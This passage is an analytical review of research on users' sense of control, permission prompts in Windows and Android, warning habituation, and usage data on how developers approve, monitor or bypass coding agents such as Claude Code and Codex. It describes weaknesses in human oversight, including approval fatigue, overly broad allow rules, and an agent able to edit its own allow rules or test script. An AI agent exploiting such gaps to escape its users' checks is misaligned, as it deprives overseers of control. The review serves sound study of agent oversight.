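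The earlier dummy slider may have been useful, which could explain the gap. The feed in the 2018 study displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider brought up new ones. In the later study, participants could scroll through as many posts as they liked. Hsu and colleagues ran further experiments with regular Twitter users, some of whom tried several versions of the feed, as in the original study. They again found only small effects.

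Most people in the main experiment ignored the slider, and only 28% of those with the dummy version used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. People who felt more in control were also more satisfied. Those who had a slider but never used it were no more satisfied than people without one, which differs from what Rieth and colleagues found. Perhaps an unused choice matters more to people at work than to people looking at a feed for a minute.

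In the follow-up experiments, participants who had a slider but did not use it reported feeling more in control but did not enjoy the feed more. Hsu and colleagues suggest that these participants meant they could have changed the feed, whereas those who had moved the slider meant they had succeeded in changing it. A developer who reports feeling in control of an agent could likewise mean either that they can stop it or that it has been doing what they want.

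The description of a system can alone change how people rate their experience. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told participants that an AI system would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to them, for instance by analyzing their webcam image, but no such system existed. The description raised expectations in an experiment with 369 people, and in a second with 100 people it also raised participants' ratings of their own performance. It had no significant effect on their error rate in either experiment. Developers who say in a survey that they feel more productive in a new mode could therefore be responding to how the vendor described it.

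### Reliability and the sense of agency

Other researchers have studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's own actions and their effects. In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) measured how the sense of agency changes with the reliability of an automated system. They recruited 40 people and analyzed data from 34. On each trial, participants saw moving dots and pressed a left or right key to avoid a cloud among them. Sometimes they chose the direction, and sometimes the computer chose and they had to comply. The computer's accuracy was low, medium or high, and on half of the trials it displayed its confidence in its answer.

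Participants heard a tone after each key press and estimated the delay, rather than reporting how much control they felt. People tend to perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, and psychologists often treat greater shortening as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

By this measure, agency was highest with the least reliable system. Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with the low-reliability system and 127 with the high-reliability one. The difference appeared only when the computer displayed its confidence, with average underestimates of 184 and 121 milliseconds. Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that people put more effort into a task when they can tell that their assistant is poor, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency. They also state in their abstract that displaying confidence increased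 agency overall, but their analysis found no such effect.

By contrast, participants' average usefulness score for the system rose from 45 at its least reliable to 67 at its most reliable, and they agreed with its choices more often. If this contrast holds for agents, a survey of whether users feel in control could rank a bad agent above a good one.

The measure of agency is open to doubt, though. When the computer did not display its confidence, participants shortened the delay more when it chose for them (156 milliseconds) than when they chose freely (121 milliseconds). Because the measure rose when people lost their choice, it may reflect something other than agency, such as effort or attention. The experiment also cannot show how a sense of agency affects what people choose to delegate, because the computer's choices were compulsory.

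The earlier studies that Vantrepotte and colleagues review also had mixed results. In a flight simulator, participants' sense of agency fell as the level of automation rose. But in a pointing task, people felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command. In another experiment, assistance raised the sense of agency up to a point but lowered it once automation exceeded about 90%, although performance kept improving. Above that level, participants apparently could no longer credit themselves with the result. People seem to feel in control partly because things go well, even if a machine is responsible.

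### From feeling in control to delegating more

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) measured delegation directly. Participants made forecasts for money and chose whether to rely on their own judgment or on an imperfect statistical model. They were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Letting them make larger changes added little. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model.

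In this case, a little control led people to delegate more, and they were right to do so. It is less reassuring that they didn't care how much they could adjust the forecasts. If they had been working out how much their corrections would help, the size of the permitted adjustment should have mattered to them. They seem to have wanted some say in the result rather than any particular amount of influence. A developer with the same preference might hand over a whole project because the agent asks before deleting files, even if the main danger is that it will publish a password. A harder test would use an algorithm that forecasts worse than people do, and check whether being able to adjust it slightly makes people accept it too.

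Giving people more control over their privacy may backfire. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) varied how much control people had over the publication of their personal information. According to a summary by Hsu and colleagues, people with finer control over sharing chose to share more. Brandimarte and colleagues call this a paradox, because a protection that encourages enough extra disclosure can leave people more exposed than they would be without it.

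The participants controlled whether their information would appear, but not what other people would do with it. Allow rules have a similar gap. A rule for `npm test` lets a developer decide whether the agent may run that command, but the project's test script determines what the command does, and the agent may have just edited that script.

However, users can be right to delegate more after adding a safeguard, even if their total losses from errors rise. Suppose an agent's errors cost its user an average of $2 per action, and a new deny rule halves this to $1 by blocking the worst commands. A user who allowed 100 actions a week used to lose $200 to errors. If they respond to the rule by allowing 300, they lose $300. But if each action is worth $5 to them, their weekly gain after errors rises from $300 to $1,200. They would be delegating too much only if the additional actions did more harm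 than good.

Neither experiment shows that adjustable controls push people past that point. Dietvorst and colleagues could compare forecasts with the right answers, and the extra delegation helped. Disclosure decisions have no such right answer, because people value privacy differently. The privacy result does show that people can respond to a control by taking more of the risk it is meant to limit, which is a necessary part of the claim that settings cause excessive delegation.

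### Why these results may not carry over

Any control a person feels over a fair lottery or a dummy slider is an error, but a user who feels more in control after adding a deny rule is probably right, unless the setting fails to restrain the agent. To show that the user overestimates this control, a researcher would have to know how much the rule reduces harm and compare that with what the user believes. The lottery in which some numbers really were better suggests that people do distinguish real control from an empty choice, at least when they can see the odds.

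The experiments also differ from agent use in their stakes and feedback. Klusowski and colleagues used small prizes partly because earlier research had found the illusion of control more often with bets of 50 cents than with bets of $5. The illusion might therefore be weaker when an agent can delete someone's work. But the patients with the useless dial were in real distress, and the dial still helped them. The slider experiment was over in a minute, whereas a developer who uses an agent for months has many chances to discover that a setting does less than expected. Months without a visible failure may also convince the developer that the setting prevents failures.

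A closer parallel is a feature of slot machines that Clark and Wohl describe. Many modern machines let players choose how many lines to bet on. Playing more lines produces small wins more often, but it doesn't change the overall rate of return. Players therefore have real control, but not over what they care about most. An autonomy setting similarly affects both the number of prompts, which users see immediately, and the expected harm, which they can hardly see. A user who moves from auto mode to Manual gets more prompts and may well feel safer, but if they approve all of them, they have lost the automated review and gained no protection. Windows and Android users have answered permission prompts for much longer than users of coding agents have, and researchers have recorded how they respond.

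## Permission prompts in Windows and Android

User Account Control (UAC) in Windows asks for permission before a program changes the whole system, for instance by installing software or turning off the firewall. Microsoft introduced it with Windows Vista in 2007. Many users hated the prompts, and in Windows 7 Microsoft added a slider for choosing how often they appear. As with an autonomy setting, choosing fewer prompts means fewer interruptions but also fewer chances to stop something harmful. Microsoft published some of the data it used to design the slider.

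### What Vista asked and what people answered

Fathi, in *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's "Engineering Windows 7" blog, explains how the prompts in Windows Vista worked. About 75% of computers had a single account with full administrator rights, so any program the user started could change anything. Vista gave administrators two sets of rights when they logged in and normally ran their programs with the weaker set. If a program needed more, Windows switched to a screen that malware could not tamper with and asked the user to approve. People without administrator rights had to enter an administrator's password.

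The post also gives figures from people who agreed to share their usage data. In Vista's first months, they saw at least one prompt in 50% of sessions, where a session ran from logon to logoff or for 24 hours. After the first service pack, this fell to 33%. Home users with administrator rights approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one.

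Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit because there were so many. The approval rate can't establish this, and it rose slightly as the prompts became rarer. Many prompts probably followed something the user had just decided to do. One user complained of being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do", and for that user "yes" was nearly always the right answer. The laboratory result is better evidence of a problem, since people who don't know why a prompt appeared can hardly judge whether to allow the change. When Microsoft tested redesigned prompts, 83% of participants could explain them, so the problem came largely from the original design.

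The prompts had a clearer effect on software companies. Many programs had required administrator rights they didn't need, which now annoyed customers by triggering prompts. The number of different programs and tasks that triggered prompts fell from 775,312 to 168,149 by August 2008. A program that runs with fewer rights can do less damage, even if the user never reads a prompt.

### The Windows 7 slider

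Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* described the slider's four positions in January 2009. At the top position, Windows prompts the user before every system-level change, as Vista did. At the next, the default, it prompts only when a program tries to make a change, not when users adjust Windows settings themselves. The third position works the same way but without the protected screen, and the lowest turns UAC off.

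DeVaan's *Update on UAC* reports that Microsoft split a group of test users evenly between the top two positions before settling on the default. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions at the top position and 4% at the default. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how often Microsoft's security software had to remove malware. However, DeVaan does not say how many people took part, and a small test could easily have missed a difference in something as rare as an infection.

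Because Microsoft assigned the positions, the test doesn't show what people would have chosen. The company's posts about the slider don't say how many people moved it, or in which direction. A reader commenting in Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* guessed that "most people only ever change the UAC level once (if at all)". This would fit the Fribourg experiments, where most operators settled on one level of automation. If the guess is right, Microsoft's default setting affected how often prompts appeared more than users' judgment did.

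The default didn't prompt for the user's own changes, so Windows had to determine whether the user or a program was making each change. Frantzen (2009) pointed out in *Windows 7* that this is tricky. In the test version, a malicious program could imitate the user's keystrokes and turn UAC off without triggering a prompt. DeVaan replied that such a program would already have to be running on the computer, and that UAC was not a security boundary. After further complaints, Microsoft required confirmation for any change to the slider. The same problem arises if an AI agent can edit the file containing its own allow rules.

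Microsoft also removed some prompts. According to Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*, Windows 7 let people without administrator rights do more without approval. Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims* reported the company's early estimate that there would be 29% fewer prompts overall.

### What Android users noticed

Early versions of Android asked for permission only once, before installing an app. They listed the app's permissions, such as reading the user's contacts or sending text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android's designers chose this arrangement because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to say "OK" to everything.

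Most people ignored the permissions list anyway. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and interviews with another 25. The researchers watched the interviewees install an app. Of the 24 with usable results, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of the ten who knew about it said they used to look but had stopped. In the survey, too, about 17% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

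Few people understood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers also asked 25 interviewees whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

People may also have overstated how cautious they were. In the survey, 57% said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only five of the 25 interviewees could describe such a case in any detail. Two of those five were very poor at explaining what permissions meant. Developers surveyed about how carefully they supervise an agent could exaggerate in the same way.

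Felt and colleagues advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until users understood them better. They argued that individual choices would complicate the interface without giving users more control. The same objection applies to allow rules, which help users delegate precisely only if they know what each rule covers.

### When an old decision no longer fits

With Android 6, released in 2015, Google moved the permission prompt to the moment when an app first tried to use a sensitive type of data. People could now consider what they were doing when the app asked, but Android applied their answer to all of that app's later requests for the same data, even when they were doing something else.

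Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, studied how often the circumstances change. They gave modified phones to 36 people for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off. Participants later looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when apps made some of the more sensitive requests. They would have blocked 29% of those from visible apps and 43% of those from apps in the background. Someone might share their location with a weather app while checking the forecast but object if it kept tracking them all day. Android could not prompt users every time, though, because apps used the sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds.

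In 2017, a larger study by Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, collected 4,224 answers from 131 people over an average of 32 days. About once a day, a participant's phone described something an app had just accessed and asked whether they would have allowed it. The researchers calculated how well Android's policy would have worked if it had applied each person's first answer about an app and a type of data to every later request by that app for that type of data. For the median participant, the first answer matched 84% of later answers.

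The policy predicted some participants' later answers much better than others'. Just over half of participants gave the same answer at least 90% of the time, regardless of the circumstances, and their first answers matched 93% of their later ones. The rest varied their answers more, partly according to whether the app was visible, and their first answers matched only 64% of their later ones. By comparison, someone who refuses 70% of requests at random will match their own first answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The 93% match isn't evidence of good judgment, since someone who allows every request without reading it would match their first answer every time.

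Asking separately about visible and invisible use did not improve the match. The researchers did better with a model that combined the circumstances of a request with the user's earlier answers in similar situations, and prompted the user when a prediction was uncertain. It predicted people's decisions 96.8% of the time. People's choices evidently followed a pattern that one answer per app could not capture.

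These percentages measure agreement with what people said they wanted. Their answers did not affect the app, so refusing had no consequences for them, and they refused 60% of requests. In Vista, where refusing a prompt could mean giving up on installing a program, people refused only about 10%. The requests were very different, but the consequences of refusing probably explain some of the gap. A developer who refuses an agent's command may likewise have to find another way to finish the job, which is a reason to approve the command even after reading it carefully.

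### Measuring habituation

Some researchers have studied habituation by measuring attention instead of counting clicks. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Participants saw each of 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated their severity. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between viewings, for instance by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling as they appeared.

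Participants looked less closely as the week went on. Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the brain's visual areas also fell with repetition. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier paper by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, had found a sharp drop in visual-area activity by the second viewing.

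Changing a warning's appearance slowed habituation but did not prevent it. Within a day, each repetition of an unchanging warning reduced the number of these resting points by about 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for a changing one, so habituation was about a third slower.

Fewer eye movements don't necessarily lead to worse decisions, because people may recognize a familiar warning faster. Participants also saw 260 images a day while lying in a scanner, unlike in ordinary computer use. Vance and colleagues therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their mobile devices and saw about five permission warnings a day. Even at this rate, people heeded the warnings substantially less by the end, although those who saw changing warnings continued to heed them at a high rate.

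Another experiment that Vance and colleagues review may be more relevant to agents. Researchers showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. A coding agent's prompts also have the same frame and buttons each time while the text changes, and testers of one such agent caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. New text in each prompt may not be enough to hold a user's attention if the prompts all look alike.

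### Warnings that people heed

People do take some warnings seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to users who shared their data. The warnings appeared before pages that might contain malware or be phishing for passwords, and before sites whose security certificate the browser could not verify. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

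| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and phishing warnings were almost never false alarms, so the share of people who turned back is effectively the share of real threats avoided. That share ranged from 77% to 93%, whereas Anthropic's paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The browser warnings had several advantages over an agent's prompts, since they filled the whole page, advised people to leave, and were rare. Chrome installations that displayed any malware warnings averaged 2.8 in about five weeks.

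People ignored certificate warnings far more often, although these were not much more frequent, at 3.7 per affected Chrome installation. Many of these warnings have a harmless cause, such as a mistake by the site's owner. People may have learned which warnings were usually right and responded accordingly, which would be a form of calibration.

Design may explain only part of the 37-percentage-point gap between the click-through rates for Firefox's and Chrome's certificate warnings. Firefox displayed a picture of a policeman, called the connection "untrusted" and required three clicks to continue, while Chrome required only one. Akhawe and Felt think the appearance probably mattered, but they doubt that the extra clicks did, because 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. They also identify differences unrelated to persuasion. For example, Chrome didn't let users click through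 at all on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

Another difference is that Firefox remembered a user's decision to continue, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite its certificate problem. Firefox warns them about the second site only once, so their click-through rate is 50%. In Chrome it is 90%, though they behave the same way in both. Similarly, when a coding agent's user saves an allow rule, their approval rate falls because the routine approvals are no longer counted, even if the user is no more careful than before.

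Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Firefox users on Windows. Linux does not stop people from typing a password into a fake website, though it might protect them from some malware. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be less averse to risk. If so, programmers may not supervise their agents more carefully than other people do.

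### From apps to agents

Habituation is likely to be a bigger problem with coding agents than it was with UAC. Microsoft's test users became irritated after two prompts in a session, and an agent that needs approval for every command can show more than that in a few minutes. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, a higher share than Vista users approved.

Understanding an agent's prompts is a different task from understanding Android's, however. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and developers had to declare in advance which ones their app would use. Each permission had a fixed meaning that users could in principle learn, though few did. An agent writes new commands as it works, and a small change can turn a harmless command into a destructive one. `rm -r build` deletes a folder that the agent can usually recreate, while `rm -r data` may delete the only copy of someone's research. A user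 has to read each command and know what is in the folder.

Agent users have some advantages over phone owners. They set the task themselves, they are often at the keyboard when the prompt appears, and many can understand the command. Most of the Android requests came from apps people did not know were running.

Agent users get less help from other people than Windows and Android users do. In the Android interviews, 22 of 25 people read reviews before installing an app, and Felt and colleagues hoped that the few who understood permissions could use reviews to warn everyone else, which could work because everyone installs the same app. Similarly, when a software company fixed a Windows program that demanded unnecessary rights, the prompts stopped for all its customers. But a command an agent writes for one user's project may never appear anywhere else, so nobody else can check it in advance.

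The Windows 7 distinction between changes made by the user and changes made by a program is not much use for agents, because all of an agent's actions come from a program working on the user's behalf. The user needs to know which of those actions go beyond the request. Saved approvals are also riskier with agents than with Android apps. An old answer on Android could stop fitting when circumstances changed, but it still covered only one app and one type of data. A broad allow rule for an agent, such as `python *`, has no such limit.

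## Usage records from Claude Code

Companies that run coding agents can record how often users approve a command, interrupt the agent or turn off its prompts. These records cover far more people than an experiment can, and those people are doing their own work over months. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. The study also draws on 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could examine those actions only one at a time, without knowing which belonged to the same task.

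To protect privacy, a Claude model read the sessions instead of the researchers and classified them, for instance by task complexity or the reason for an interruption. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that Clio, the company's tool for such work, leaves out private details and extracts only general patterns. The researchers therefore could not check most of the model's labels by hand. Simple counts, such as the share of turns that users interrupted, should be more reliable than those labels.

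### Auto-approval and interruptions

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

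Anthropic thinks beginners check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users have learned that the agent is reliable and moved from approving its actions to monitoring them. But they may also have turned off the prompts because they were tired of them. That could still be sensible, but the choice would depend on the user's patience rather than the agent's reliability.

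Long-term users had enough experience to learn from. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so an agent takes about 30,000 actions over 750 sessions. If it errs once in 1,000 actions, it makes about 30 mistakes in that time, compared with two in the first 50 sessions. Users who noticed those mistakes would know far more about their agent than the army aviators could learn about their automation in twenty minutes.

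However, many people did not wait for such evidence. A fifth of newcomers' sessions already ran without manual approval, and because manual approval was the default, someone must have changed the setting. Serious mistakes were rare, so few of those users can have known how often the agent made them, unless they had learned it from colleagues.

The increase in interruptions fits the idea that users moved to monitoring, but some increase would have happened anyway, because users who turn prompts off can no longer object to an action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. This probably can't explain the whole increase. If users interrupted at one fixed rate when they auto-approve and at another when they don't, they would have to interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and only 1% of the others for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% as auto-approval goes from 20% to 40%. Such a large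 gap seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more even in the same setting. They may be more attentive, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, which Anthropic also considers possible.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. According to the model's labels, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Interrupting also can't stop an action that takes effect immediately. A user who is watching can stop a long rewrite halfway through, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

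### Who reaches 750 sessions

The figures on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. A user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by the time the study appeared on February 18. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 8 of the 20 and 12 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, auto-approvers will make up 40% of those who remain. The rate of auto-approval will have doubled with experience, although nobody has learned anything or grown tired of prompts. It is plausible that auto-approvers are more likely to reach 750 sessions, because people who have to answer every prompt get through fewer sessions and may be more likely to give up on the tool.

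The average also doesn't show how each person uses the setting. Every experienced user might auto-approve 40% of their sessions, perhaps choosing the safer tasks, which would be calibrated delegation. Or 40% of users might auto-approve every session and the rest none, in which case each would have settled on a personal level, as most of the Fribourg operators did. The published curve is consistent with both cases. Anthropic could distinguish them because it can link sessions from the same user.

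Models and tasks also change while users gain experience. A user's 750th session usually took place months after their first, often with a newer model. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the estimated value of the average session's work rose by 27%. It makes sense to give a more reliable agent more autonomy, but deployment calls for more caution than most bug fixes because a mistake can reach customers at once. An increase in auto-approval could therefore be too large or too small, depending on whether the change in models or the change in tasks mattered more.

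### Longer turns and fewer interventions

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed during the study, but the longest turns grew considerably. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, whereas gains in capability alone would have caused jumps when new models were released, and suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. By then the number of users was growing quickly, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

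The length of a turn is a poor measure of trust, however. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an outside analysis of Claude Code records from the spring of 2026, found that the longest turns did depend on the model. With Claude Opus 4.6, the length that one in 1,000 turns exceeded stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With the newer Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90. Some long turns were also mostly waiting. One agent ran for over three hours because an automated build-and-test process had to finish.

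Jellyfish Research also reports that people were active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns and in 9% of ordinary ones. Much of this difference comes from the length of the turns rather than from less supervision, since two minutes of attention is 40% of a five-minute turn but 2% of a 100-minute one.

The best sign that people supervise an agent less as it becomes more reliable comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure covers all sessions. Interventions would also fall if employees kept watching just as closely and found fewer mistakes to correct, which would be sensible supervision but not evidence that anyone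 had chosen a better setting.

Anthropic concludes that users grant less autonomy than the models can handle, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns with an estimate from METR, an AI evaluation organization. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is weak, partly because METR's figure is the time a human would need, not how long the agent runs, as Anthropic says. The figure is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and someone who expects an agent to fail that often has good reason to check on it early.

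Claude Code also stops on its own to ask users questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Auto-approval is safer when an agent asks at the right moments, but the study doesn't establish that Claude Code does. Some of its questions may be unnecessary, and features such as plan mode may produce others.

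Among the agents that customers had built, humans appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. If agents make more mistakes on complex work, calibrated delegation would normally produce the opposite pattern. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks also aren't necessarily risky, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. When a model scored the actions for risk and autonomy, few groups of similar actions scored high on both. This may not reflect caution, because so few actions were risky that high scores on both would be rare even if autonomy were unrelated to risk.

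### Approvals, plans and allow rules

The later figures are more consistent with user fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic said that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, which means the share that users refused had fallen from 7% to 3%.

Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests. The group answering prompts also changed in between, because Anthropic previewed auto mode on March 24 and released it to everyone on July 10. If mainly impatient users left for auto mode, the approval rate among the rest should have fallen. It should also have fallen as more people wrote allow rules, which remove routine approvals from the count. The increase suggests that some other change outweighed both effects, but we cannot tell from the approval rate whether the users or the agent changed.

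Users reject Claude Code's plans much more often than its commands, turning down 39% of them. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. The rejections do show that users don't approve everything, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and a user would refuse each one 3% of the time, they will reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without scrutinizing each choice any more closely. Sending a plan back is also a normal way to improve it, whereas refusing a command delays work the user has already requested.

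Still, attention to plans fits how people divide the work with the agent. In the sessions that Anthropic analyzed for its expertise report, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Checking the plan is a good way to avoid getting the wrong program, but it protects less against harmful commands, because an agent can delete the wrong folder while carrying out a good plan.

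Allow rules are a better test of whether users distinguish between kinds of action. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written by hand an allow rule for shell commands (text commands that control a computer). That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules, such as `python *`, that are nearly as broad.

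The wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are of all users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had a very broad one. If they are only of those who had written a rule, about half had. Either way, many users gave up the precision that allow rules offer. Someone who had learned where the agent was reliable would more likely allow a few specific commands, such as the one that runs tests. Anthropic says many users wrote the broad rules "for convenience".

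Some of these users may also have misunderstood how much they were allowing, as Android users often did with app permissions. Researchers cannot tell such a mistake from a deliberate choice using only a record of settings.

By August, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure includes both users who once gave permanent permission for `npm test` and users who have worked without prompts for months.

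A more informative figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. This is a share of sessions, so heavy users have more weight. If one user in 16 always chose bypass mode and ran five times as many sessions as each of the others, the figure would be 25% even if nobody else used bypass mode. Some of the bypass sessions presumably ran safely in containers, but Anthropic did not publish how many.

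### Does expertise change how people direct the agent?

If people learn to delegate well, those who know a task best should be better at delegating it. The expertise report examined about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. A model rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they usually corrected the agent or it corrected them. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a program must follow could count as an expert without knowing how to code.

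In a typical novice session, each instruction led to about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 in an expert session, a difference of 140%. After Anthropic adjusted for factors including the kind of work, its estimated value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from experts doing different work.

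Experts' sessions also went better. The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, and 15% of novice sessions met it, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Novices gave up with no code written in 19% of the sessions where something went wrong, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. An agent may thus be more reliable for someone who can describe the task well and notice mistakes, so it would make sense for that person to delegate more.

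The ratings may exaggerate this, however, because a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who corrects the agent in a session that goes well will look expert partly because it went well. More importantly, the number of actions per instruction doesn't measure the autonomy setting, since an expert whose instruction leads to 12 actions may have approved each one. The report shows that experts get more work out of each instruction, but not that they choose better settings.

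### Other companies' records

OpenAI's own staff have set the same overly broad rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that "a sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had created a permanent rule for `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another copy of the agent with its restrictions off. The habit is evidently not limited to Claude Code's menus. Ignorance may not fully explain it either, since people who work at an AI company should understand the risk better than most.

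Automated review quickly became popular within OpenAI, and by the end of April 2026 it accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed there. People who bypass prompts may therefore object only to being interrupted, not to oversight itself, although company policy could also have encouraged the change.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's largest published study of Codex use, measured how much work people delegate, how long agents run and how many run at once. The share of sampled individual users who made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These users were delegating larger tasks, but they may have approved every command along the way, so the study has little bearing on permissions.

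The study does raise a problem for the idea that experienced users have moved to monitoring. Of the OpenAI workers who used Codex in one week in June 2026, 28.6% had five or more agents running at once at some point. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at once. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that 86.6% of its most active users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of more typical users. A person running five agents can give each only a fifth of their attention on average. If Claude Code's heaviest users work the same way, the people who auto-approve most may also be the least able to monitor.

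Approving each action doesn't solve this problem either. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland say in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that approval fatigue gets worse when engineers switch between prompts from several agents. They report that Cursor's agents stopped 40% less often when sandboxed, and that a third of requests on supported systems ran in a sandbox. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that about 7% of chats under Cursor's automated review interrupted the user at least once. These figures show a drop in interruptions, but not how many users chose each setting or why.

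Even a record of the setting may not reflect a deliberate choice. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user complained about a pre-ticked box labeled "Enable Auto-review" in the approval prompt. A reply confirmed that clicking "Run" without unticking the box switched the user to automated review from then on. Cursor's records would presumably show this as a choice of more autonomy, although the user had meant to approve only one command.

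GitHub's Copilot would make a useful comparison. In the Visual Studio Code editor, it lets users choose between "Default", "Bypass Approvals" and "Autopilot" for each session (GitHub, 2026), so its usage records could show whether people change the autonomy level from one task to the next. GitHub does not seem to have published these records.

### The missing reliability data

None of these companies has published how reliable its agent is at each type of task for each user. Without that information, we can't tell whether someone who auto-approves test runs but reviews deployments has judged the agent correctly, or whether someone who auto-approves everything works on projects where nothing can go badly wrong. The records also don't include how much damage an error would do, which depends on what else the agent can reach and whether the user has backups.

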